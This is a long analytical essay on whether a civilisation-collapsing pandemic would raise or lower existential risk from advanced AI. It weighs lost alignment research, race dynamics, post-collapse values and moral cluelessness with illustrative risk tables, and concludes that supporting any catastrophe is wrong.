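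Practical skill is harder to save. An experienced researcher knows which training methods fail, how to interpret a strange result, and which published findings to distrust. If a pandemic killed 90 per cent of people at random, about 60 of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers counted in 2025 would survive, and most would have to spend their time finding food. If recovery took a century, none of them would live to help with the second attempt. They could pass on only what they had written down or taught, and few people would want to learn alignment while there were no data centres.

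Losing alignment research matters less if the collapse comes before transformative AI. In MacAskill's scenario, humanity has solved alignment and then loses the solution. Before transformative AI, researchers have only partial results, many of which may not apply to much more capable systems. Losing them would set later researchers back some years, but researchers would have had to find the missing parts of the solution even without a collapse.

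### Which knowledge survives

The worst case for a second attempt may be that people lose what they knew about alignment but keep what they knew about making AI more capable. Capabilities knowledge may be more likely to survive because many more people have it, and because it is useful for making money, which would give survivors more reason to preserve it. It may also be easier to recover, because its results are easier to check.

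Yet preserving knowledge of how to build advanced AI could also help safety. A rebuilt society would probably have the designs long before it had enough chips to run them. Researchers could spend those years training small models and studying how they go wrong, already knowing roughly what the larger ones would look like. Nobody had that opportunity the first time. Many researchers doubted neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, until about 2012, so hardly anyone studied how to align them.

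A second attempt would be safer only if people used the opportunity to make it so. Chipmakers would keep improving their products during the delay, mostly for customers outside AI. Once chips were good enough, a company could follow the old AI designs and train a very capable system almost at once. This kind of hardware overhang would leave much less time between the first useful AI systems and the first dangerous ones.

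Later researchers might not need the old alignment work if they could easily rediscover it. Many current safety methods closely resemble the methods that make AI useful. For example, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, both to improve its reasoning and to discourage harmful behaviour. A society able to build capable AI would therefore probably find these safety methods too.

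Easy rediscovery of today's methods is only partly reassuring. If those methods are good enough for superintelligence, the first attempt is fairly safe and a collapse could improve little. If they aren't, a society that rediscovered them would have the same problem we have now. Easy rediscovery therefore mostly brings p2 close to p0. For p2 to be well below p0, the later society would need better methods, more time, or more caution.

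### Would people remember the disaster?

Survivors of a collapse might become more careful with dangerous technology and teach their descendants to be careful too. MacAskill lists this as a reason a second attempt could be safer, but he doesn't think the effect would be large, partly because the 1918 influenza pandemic did so little to prepare people for Covid-19.

People haven't learned much from Covid-19 either. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before 2020. He thinks the situation is worse in some ways, because pandemics are now a more partisan subject and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen.

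The response to Covid-19 was arguably still better than it would have been in a world that had never had a pandemic. Companies had effective vaccines within a year, helped by earlier research on the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Those outbreaks were in 2003 and 2012, recent enough that some of the same scientists were still working on coronaviruses in 2020. Covid-19 suggests that a disaster can improve preparation for a similar one a decade or two later, but a second attempt at advanced AI might come centuries after the pandemic and would involve a different danger.

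A society that remembered the pandemic might build excellent hospitals and still be careless with AI. The memory would do more for AI safety if people believed that AI had contributed to the pandemic, since they might then distrust AI for generations. They might also turn against science in general, which would delay the second attempt without making it safer.

Records of the earlier civilisation could have a greater effect than memories of its end. People would know from the start that advanced AI was possible, and that many of the people building it had feared it would kill everyone. Governments could discuss rules for AI long before any company had an interest in opposing them. The first time, most governments took up the subject only when large companies were already competing. But if civilisation collapsed before transformative AI, the records would contain warnings about AI but no AI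 catastrophe, and some readers would conclude that the warnings had been exaggerated.

### A race that starts earlier

The same knowledge could make the second attempt more dangerous. Investors in the first attempt took decades to put serious money into neural networks. In the second, they would know that larger models trained with more computing power become more capable, and governments would know that AI could provide military power. Both might start spending as soon as the first suitable chips appeared.

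Something similar happened with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Spies had supplied important details, but Soviet leaders could also commit enormous resources because they knew that a bomb would work. Old papers and textbooks on AI would give every country in a rebuilt world the same advantage.

If faster growth made people richer, they might fight less over what they had and be able to afford more safety work. Everyone would also start with much the same old designs, so no country would need to fear that a rival had a secret method. But equal starting points can make a race closer, and in the race model described earlier, teams have more reason to skimp on safety when a small gain in speed can decide the winner.

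A rebuilt world might still have fewer competitors at first. If only one region recovered the ability to make advanced chips, its government could decide how fast AI developed, provided it controlled its own companies. Its lead would last only until other regions built chip factories too.

### Regression to the mean

More ordinary results tend to follow extreme ones. A student who gets the top mark on one test will probably do a little worse on the next, because the top mark was partly luck. Likewise, a society that replaced today's would probably handle AI worse if today's is handling it unusually well, and better if today's is handling it unusually badly.

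MacAskill thinks present society is on track to do unusually well, although he adds that this is a low bar, so his example has a 5 per cent risk in the first run and 20 per cent in the rerun. He may have in mind that the leading companies employ safety researchers, that some of their executives publicly discuss the danger, and that journalists can criticise them. A world where a military dictatorship built AI in secret would probably be more dangerous.

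Nobody has seen another industrial civilisation try to develop advanced AI, so we have no average to compare ourselves with. Another society could be safer than ours if, for example, it spent far more on safety research, as Jones recommends, or developed AI through a single international project. We may also overrate our own society because we grew up in it.

We can put regression to the mean into numbers. Suppose the average industrial society would have a 20 per cent risk, and that a rebuilt society would inherit half of whatever makes ours better or worse than average. With r at 90 per cent, the results are:

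| First-run risk (p0) | Rerun risk (p2) | Total risk after a collapse | Effect of the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 21.3% | Much worse |
| 10% | 15% | 23.5% | Much worse |
| 20% | 20% | 28% | Worse |
| 30% | 25% | 32.5% | Slightly worse |
| 50% | 35% | 41.5% | Better |

On these assumptions, a collapse lowers existential risk only if the first-run risk is above about 35 per cent. The 20 per cent average is invented, and a pessimist might reject it. Someone who puts the first-run risk at 50 per cent because alignment is hard for everyone should also put the average near 50 per cent. The rerun would then be no safer, and a collapse would raise total risk from 50 to 55 per cent. A collapse therefore looks beneficial only to someone who thinks the first attempt is very dangerous and the average attempt much less so.

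The pandemic itself would be evidence about our society. According to MacAskill, a world that comes close to destroying itself is more likely to be badly coordinated and vulnerable in other ways. If people caused a pandemic that killed billions, we should raise our estimate of p0 for the society that let it happen. But if man-made pandemics are more common in free societies, as some people argue, the society that collapsed may have been better than average in other respects. A natural pandemic would be weaker evidence either way.

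For people whose main worry is that alignment is hard, p2 is probably close to p0. For people who think the first run is fairly safe, p2 should be several points higher, because a safe first run suggests some luck and because the race could start earlier the second time. Someone who puts p0 at 20 per cent could defend anything from 15 to 30 per cent for p2. That whole range is above the break-even value, which is 11.1 per cent if r is 90 per cent, so a collapse would very probably raise existential risk.

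### Would the rebuilt society have better values?

Even if a second attempt avoided existential catastrophe, the surviving society might use its technology well or badly. In *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, Aldred (2022) asks readers of an online forum to imagine 100 worlds like ours in which 90 per cent of people die and technology later recovers completely. The readers estimate in how many of these worlds humanity would end up with better, similar or worse values than before, judged over the very long run. Democracy and equality are examples of good values, and totalitarianism is an example of bad ones.

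Aldred expects worse values in 50 of the worlds, similar ones in 20 and better ones in 30. One commenter, Sharmake, expects worse values in 69 and better ones in one. Another, Jack_S, expects better values in 55 and worse ones in 45, but stresses how uncertain this is. Charles_Guthmann gives each outcome a third, says he has almost no idea, and notes that the answer depends on how different values must be before they stop counting as similar. These are guesses by a few interested people, and their disagreement is more informative than their average.

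Jack_S describes the main arguments on both sides from a reading group. One side argues that if our values are about average for a society with our technology, a rebuilt society should end up with similar values. Its values might even be better, because survivors would start with modern moral ideas instead of those of 1000 BC. The other side argues that we may have been unusually lucky, since most past societies had much worse values and a fascist or communist empire could have dominated the twentieth century. If a collapse destroyed education and literacy, survivors might have to repeat much of that history without the same luck.

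Davidmanheim doubts that we have been lucky, because he thinks other dominant empires could have led to a more equal economy or an earlier concern for improving the world. He also expects most modern values to survive as long as fewer than 99 per cent of people die, although some social norms might never recover. That seems plausible for values people teach their children, but less so for habits that need working institutions, such as accepting defeat in an election.

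Nick Beckstead, in his essay for Open Philanthropy, is also cautious about assuming that history would repeat itself. The past few centuries brought democracy, religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery and greater equality for women, and he knows of no other period with comparable progress. He guesses that people agree even less about what caused this progress than about what caused the industrial revolution. Without knowing the causes, we can't be confident that it would happen again.

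There are some reasons to expect a second attempt to be safer. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik discusses the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that sustained innovation requires institutions that share power widely. If they are right, societies with better politics should tend to reach advanced technology first. Tomasik also considers the idea that people who rebuilt civilisation would have had to learn to cooperate. He replies that a dictator, or strong loyalty within a group that hates outsiders, can also stop people fighting one another. He thinks advanced technology is more inevitable than democracy because military competition forces countries to adopt new technology, and he gives present-day China as an example of an advanced country that isn't a democracy.

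MacAskill thinks the world is more democratic today than we should expect it to be if history were rerun. He also expects that people after a catastrophe would be less trusting, less cooperative and less open to new moral ideas. Elsewhere he admits that he doesn't find the case for expecting worse values very strong, and that people who like liberal democracy have an obvious reason to be biased towards it.

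Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, thinks differences in how well people coordinate after a collapse would matter more than differences in their values. This may well be right for AI. Two countries that both value freedom could still race to build a dangerous system, and countries with less admirable values could agree on inspections and comply with them.

Values would matter little if all surviving societies eventually became about equally good. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* examines this idea as part of a wider argument against focusing only on existential catastrophe. Even if societies would eventually converge, transformative AI might arrive first. A religious dictatorship ruling a rebuilt society could use AI to permanently enforce beliefs that later generations might otherwise have abandoned within a century.

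A change in values could easily matter more than the change in existential risk. Suppose p0 and p2 are both 20 per cent and r is 90 per cent. The chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is then 80 per cent without a collapse and 72 per cent with one. The expected value of the future would be the same in both cases if the rebuilt society's future were about 11 per cent better than ours would have been. If that future were instead 20 per cent worse, a collapse would reduce expected value by 28 per cent, compared with 10 per cent from the added existential risk alone.

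Jack_S's reading group noted the uncomfortable implication that someone who cared only about the long-run future, and was confident that values would be better after a collapse, might consider one acceptable. The evidence can't support that confidence. Tomasik would reject the implication even if the benefits were real, because too many people care deeply about preventing such disasters and anyone who wants a more cooperative future can work for one in ways that others would welcome.

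## Adding up the effects, and what follows for priorities

Suppose that the first run carries a 20 per cent risk of existential catastrophe (p0), that a pandemic has a 10 per cent chance of causing a collapse (c), that civilisation recovers from 95 per cent of collapses (r), and that the rerun carries a 25 per cent risk (p2). After a collapse, the chance of a good outcome is 0.95 × 0.75, or 71.25 per cent, so the risk is 28.75 per cent. With the pandemic, the total risk is

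0.9 × pA + 0.1 × 28.75%

This is below 20 per cent only if pA, the risk in worlds where civilisation doesn't collapse, is below about 19 per cent. So the delay would have to make those worlds about one percentage point safer just to make up for the worlds where it does.

All these numbers are illustrative. Changing one at a time shows how much each matters:

| Change | Highest pA at which the pandemic lowers total risk |
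|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| c = 1% | 19.9% |
| c = 20% | 17.8% |
| r = 75% | 17.4% |
| r = 98% | 19.3% |
| p2 = 15% | 20.1% |
| p2 = 30% | 18.5% |

Changing p0 alone makes less sense, because most reasons for raising it are also reasons for raising p2 and pA. If p0 and p2 are both 50 per cent, pA has to be below 49.7 per cent.

### What pA might be

In the earlier examples of a four-year slump, changes in the amount of safety research moved a 20 per cent risk to between about 17 and 22 per cent. A 30 per cent loss of income raised the risk by as much as 3.4 points in one version of Jones's model and by almost nothing in another. More hostile and authoritarian governments added 3 points in an invented example. Simply adding the largest harmful effects to the original 20 per cent gives about 28 per cent, so a rough range for pA is 17 to 28 per cent. Most of that range is above 20, but its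 ends are no more reliable than the examples they come from.

How low pA must be depends heavily on the size of the pandemic. With p0 at 20 per cent, p2 at 25 per cent, and values of c close to those suggested earlier, the limits are:

| Share of people killed | Assumed c | Limit on pA if r = 95% | r = 90% | r = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% | Just under 20% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.8% | 19.6% |
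| 50% | 15% | 18.5% | 17.8% | 15.8% |
| 90% | 60% | 6.9% | 1.3% | Impossible |

At 3 or 10 per cent mortality, collapse hardly affects the result, which depends almost entirely on whether the surviving world handles AI better or worse. That is still the largest uncertainty at 50 per cent mortality, where raising pA from 17 to 28 per cent changes the total risk by about 9 percentage points, while raising r from 75 to 98 per cent changes it by less than 3. At 90 per cent mortality, the same change in pA changes the total risk by about 4 points and the same change in r by about 10, so the prospects of recovery matter most.

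### Two sets of values

The pandemic lowers the total risk from 50 to 44 per cent under the following assumptions. Someone puts p0 at 50 per cent because companies are racing recklessly, and expects a later society to do somewhat better, with p2 at 40 per cent and r at 95 per cent. The pandemic kills 10 per cent of people, and c is 1.5 per cent. For four years, a chip shortage halves the pace of capabilities research while safety research continues at 80 per cent of its usual pace, which gains 1.2 years of safety work. If each extra year of safety work lowers the risk by a tenth, pA is 44 per cent, and the total risk is about the same.

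In a harmful case, p0 is 20 per cent and a pandemic kills half of humanity. Lost safety research adds 2 percentage points to the risk, poverty adds 2 and worse politics adds 3, so pA is 27 per cent. With c at 15 per cent, r at 90 per cent and p2 at 25 per cent, the total risk is 27.8 per cent.

For the pandemic to help, safety research would have to hold up much better than capabilities research, and the deaths of more than 800 million people would have to leave governments and companies no more reckless than before. The second condition seems especially unlikely. If p0 were 20 per cent, the same extra research would lower the total risk by only about 2 percentage points, and modestly worse politics could cancel that reduction. Harm therefore seems more likely than help for someone who puts p0 near 20 per cent, but for the smaller pandemics the effect could easily be close to zero.

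Even in the helpful case, where the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe rises from 50 to 56 per cent, the pandemic might not make the future better in expectation. If the survivors' future were about 11 per cent worse than ours would have been, the gain would disappear.

### When in the first run the pandemic comes

A collapse costs more the further the first run has safely progressed, because it throws away dangers that people have already got through. Suppose the 20 per cent risk comes in four equally dangerous stages, and that a collapse at any point leaves the same 71.25 per cent chance of eventual success:

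| Stages safely completed | Chance of success without a collapse | Loss from a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 9 points |
| One | 85% | 13 points |
| Two | 89% | 18 points |
| Three | 95% | 23 points |
| All four | 100% | 29 points |

A collapse just after the last stage causes more than three times the loss of one at the beginning. The difference would be smaller if people kept what they had learned, or if success showed that alignment was easier than they had feared. If p2 fell from 25 to 20 per cent for either reason, the loss from a collapse just after the last stage would be 24 points.

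A pandemic before transformative AI would come before the final stage, but it could come after some useful ones, such as governments agreeing on inspections or researchers finding a reliable way to detect deception in AI models. A smaller pandemic could then undo more progress in safety than in capabilities. For example, inspectors might stop work for three years while companies kept their models and chips.

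By the same arithmetic, a collapse would raise the chance of success if the first run is going badly. If tests showed a remaining risk of 40 per cent, the chance of success would be 60 per cent without a collapse and 71.25 per cent after one. But such tests would also give governments a strong reason to stop AI development on purpose, which would do far less harm than a collapse.

### Whether anyone can know the sign

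One could object that these numbers hide how little anyone knows, and that nobody can tell whether the effect on AI is even good or bad. Philosophers call this *cluelessness*. Hilary Greaves's paper *Cluelessness* distinguishes a harmless kind from a troubling one.

Helping an old lady across the road slightly changes when people meet and which children they conceive, and the effects continue for centuries. The good and bad effects probably won't cancel out, because the sum of many independent random steps tends to move further from zero as the number of steps grows. But we have no more reason to expect a future dictator if we help her than if we don't, so the unknown effects cancel in expectation. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and thinks we can ignore it.

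*Complex* cluelessness, the harder kind, arises when we have some reasons to expect one option to have systematically better consequences, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Because these arguments aren't symmetrical, we can't simply treat them as equally strong.

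A pandemic that delayed transformative AI might help AI safety by allowing more time for research, but it might also harm it by making politics worse. These effects are different in kind, and no experiment measures one against the other.

One response is to act on our best estimate. Greaves calls this the sceptical response and accepts that it may be correct. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, relates the problem to how fragile an estimate is. Two people might both think there is a 60 per cent chance that a pandemic would make AI more dangerous, but one might change to 40 per cent after reading a single good paper. A fragile estimate can still guide a decision, but its fragility makes further research more valuable.

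Greaves explores the idea that a rational person has a set of probabilities instead of one. If someone's set for pA runs from 17 to 28 per cent, a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity lowers the risk on some of those values and raises it on others. Greaves compares several rules for choosing in such cases. On a permissive rule, an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set. On a strict rule, an option is acceptable only if no alternative is better on any of them, which can leave no acceptable option.

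In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that we can't rule out the permissive rule, *maximality*. Under this rule, someone who cares only about doing the most good needn't prefer the bednet charity to one that gives sick children a day as a superhero. Saving lives is better if all else is equal, but distant effects could outweigh the difference, and reasonable probability estimates for those effects differ. Mogensen suspects that work to reduce extinction risk has the same problem, because nobody can observe whether it improves the distant future.

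Anthony DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* explores the possibility that our effects on the far future are often indeterminate in expectation, rather than good, bad or exactly neutral. The organisers of a contest for critiques of his wider argument wrote in *Announcing* that nobody had yet produced a definitive critique.

Another approach is to leave out the consequences we are clueless about. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops two versions of this approach, called bracketing. One sets aside the individuals for whom we can't tell which option is better. The other looks for the largest groups of people for whom we can tell. Either version would presumably give great weight to the people a pandemic would kill, since there is no comparable doubt that the pandemic would be bad for them.

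A drawback of bracketing is that it can rank three options in a circle, with the first better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first. Someone with such preferences might accept a series of trades that leaves everyone worse off, though Kollin and colleagues propose a way to apply bracketing over time that avoids this.

Cluelessness about the effect on AI is not a reason to favor a pandemic on any of these views, because an indeterminate effect can't count as a benefit to weigh against the deaths. It is also not a special objection to preventing pandemics, because the same reasoning would apply to measles vaccines and most other ways of saving lives.

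Whether the pandemic raises or lowers total risk is also harder to tell at 10 per cent mortality than at 90 per cent. At 10 per cent, the answer depends on small differences in pA that nobody can estimate. At 90 per cent, with p0 at 20 per cent, c at 60 per cent and r at 90 per cent or lower, the pandemic raises total risk for every pA from 17 to 28 per cent and every p2 from 15 to 30 per cent. Someone who starts with a much higher p0 could still disagree.

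Clancy faced a similar problem when he asked whether faster science does more good than harm. If engineered pandemics couldn't end civilisation, the benefits would outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers killed fewer than about 0.15 per cent of people a year. Once he includes that risk, the answer depends on whose forecasts he uses. With the domain experts' forecasts, in one version of his model, faster science is harmful if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' much lower estimates, which Clancy leans towards, the future would have to be worth far more for faster science to be harmful.

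### What the answer changes for pandemic prevention

The effect on AI is probably a small part of the case for preventing pandemics. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a pandemic kills between 10 and 50 per cent of humanity before transformative AI arrives. If such a pandemic would raise existential risk by 3 percentage points, preventing it lowers the overall risk by 0.03 points. If it would instead lower existential risk by 2 points, preventing it raises the overall risk by 0.02 points. For comparison, Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics this century at about 3.3 per cent.

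The indirect effect matters more to people who think pandemics are very unlikely to cause extinction. Clancy calculates that the domain experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times that implied by the superforecasters' forecasts. If the superforecasters are right, changes to AI and politics could therefore make up much of the long-run case for preventing pandemics.

Pandemics after transformative AI strengthen that case. In MacAskill's model, a setback at that stage can only add to existential risk.

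Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that a pandemic could do lasting harm by destroying existing democracies, even if humanity avoided extinction. Pandemics that kill many people are far more likely than pandemics that kill everyone, so it isn't obvious that people who care about the long-run future should concentrate on the worst ones. A stockpile of masks that stops a disease from killing 5 per cent of humanity could also matter for the long-run future.

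Preventing pandemics and making AI safe also increase each other's value. A pandemic that permanently ended civilisation would destroy whatever chance humanity had of a good future. Lowering p0 from 20 to 10 per cent raises that chance from 80 to 90 per cent, which makes preventing such a pandemic one-eighth more valuable. Likewise, alignment research has little long-run value if civilisation ends before anyone can use it.

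People who think AI should be delayed should still want to prevent pandemics, because a deliberate slowdown could give researchers more useful time without killing anyone. Their view might reasonably affect whether they work on AI policy or disease surveillance, but it gives them no good reason to oppose other people's surveillance work.

### Supplies, archives and refuges

Some preparations would be useful whether the pandemic's effect on AI safety was good or bad. Training spare operators for water systems and power grids would save lives and lower c. In the earlier example of an industry with ten essential jobs, having three people for each job gave a 76 per cent chance that every job would still have someone to do it after 30 per cent of people died. Having four people per job raises that chance to 92 per cent.

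Chip factories are a less clear case, because a more resilient chip supply would help hospitals and power companies get spare parts but would also shorten the delay to AI. Someone who thinks the delay would be valuable could put food, medicine, water and electricity first, which almost nobody would oppose.

An archive of alignment research is cheap. Acid-free paper and microfilm can last for centuries and need only simple tools to read. But the expected benefit is small. If an archive lowered p2 by one point, with c at 10 per cent and r at 95 per cent, it would lower total risk by about 0.1 points if a pandemic happened. It would do nothing for AI safety if civilisation never recovered, and little if later researchers could easily rediscover the same methods.

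Writing down practical knowledge would probably help sooner, and it would help even without a collapse. If a five-person safety team lost three members, good notes on failed experiments and unfinished work could let the others continue. The notes would also be worth having if several people only changed jobs.

Refuges are sealed or remote places where people with supplies, equipment and technical skills could survive an extreme pandemic. They could reduce the chance of extinction, and a refuge with engineers and teachers might speed up recovery. But a few thousand people couldn't run a modern economy. At 10 per cent mortality, refuges would hardly affect how AI develops.

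In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik doesn't think his argument for preventing disasters extends to refuges and other recovery measures. They don't prevent the disorder and conflict that follow a catastrophe, which are his main concern. They also help humanity survive to spread through space, where he fears it could cause enormous suffering. Finally, they create a moral hazard, since people who expect to recover from a disaster may try less hard to prevent it. He would make an exception for measures that keep society stable after a smaller catastrophe.

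By 2015 Tomasik had gone further and no longer supported efforts to reduce existential risks from sources other than AGI. Anyone who thinks humanity's survival would be good on balance can reject that part of his case.

His point about moral hazard doesn't depend on his priority on reducing suffering. It seems strongest for private bunkers, whose owners might expect to escape the consequences of a pandemic. A public refuge for a few thousand people would be unlikely to make a health minister less concerned about everyone else's deaths. But spending on refuges could take money from prevention, which helps far more people.

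### Why nobody should support a catastrophe

Even if catastrophes improved humanity's long-run prospects, Tomasik would refuse to support them, because so many people care deeply about preventing them. He thinks we should probably keep opposing them when doing so takes few resources.

This argument should persuade even someone who cares only about results, because a movement that welcomed mass death would lose every ally it needed. But it makes the wrongness depend partly on how other people would react, and trying to spread a disease would be just as wrong if nobody ever found out who did it.

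According to the argument from rights, each person has a claim not to be killed for the benefit of others, and a possible gain to future generations doesn't cancel that claim. Nobody who died would have agreed to the exchange. On this view, it is always wrong to cause a pandemic, and it is also wrong to stand by when one could easily help stop it, because people have a duty to rescue others. Neither the claim nor the duty requires everyone to work on pandemics instead of AI, since both jobs protect people and no one can do everything.

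The deaths also matter apart from their effect on AI. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would kill more than 800 million people, and most survivors would lose relatives or friends. These losses are more certain than the effect on AI, which depends on a long chain of guesses.

Someone who strictly maximises expected value might reply that the future is so large that even a guess about it outweighs certain deaths. Mogensen cites an estimate by Bostrom that lowering extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that estimate, a reduction of 0.00004 percentage points would be worth at least four billion lives. But the estimates of AI risk used here are uncertain by whole percentage points, which is tens of thousands of times larger than the reduction needed to outweigh four billion deaths.

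Pointing out the uncertainty isn't enough to answer this believer. Suppose there is a 55 per cent chance that a pandemic lowers existential risk by one point and a 45 per cent chance that it raises it by one point. The expected reduction is still 0.1 points, which by Bostrom's estimate outweighs the deaths thousands of times over. If a method can justify billions of deaths based on a 55 per cent guess, that is a good reason to doubt the method or to limit the decisions it is used for.

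There is also a practical reason for a firm rule against causing or supporting a catastrophe. If a thousand people each did such a calculation independently, and each had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a catastrophe would help, at least one of them almost certainly would. If people were allowed to act on their own results, one person's mistake could harm everyone. The rule therefore has to hold even for someone who has checked the numbers and believes they favour a catastrophe.
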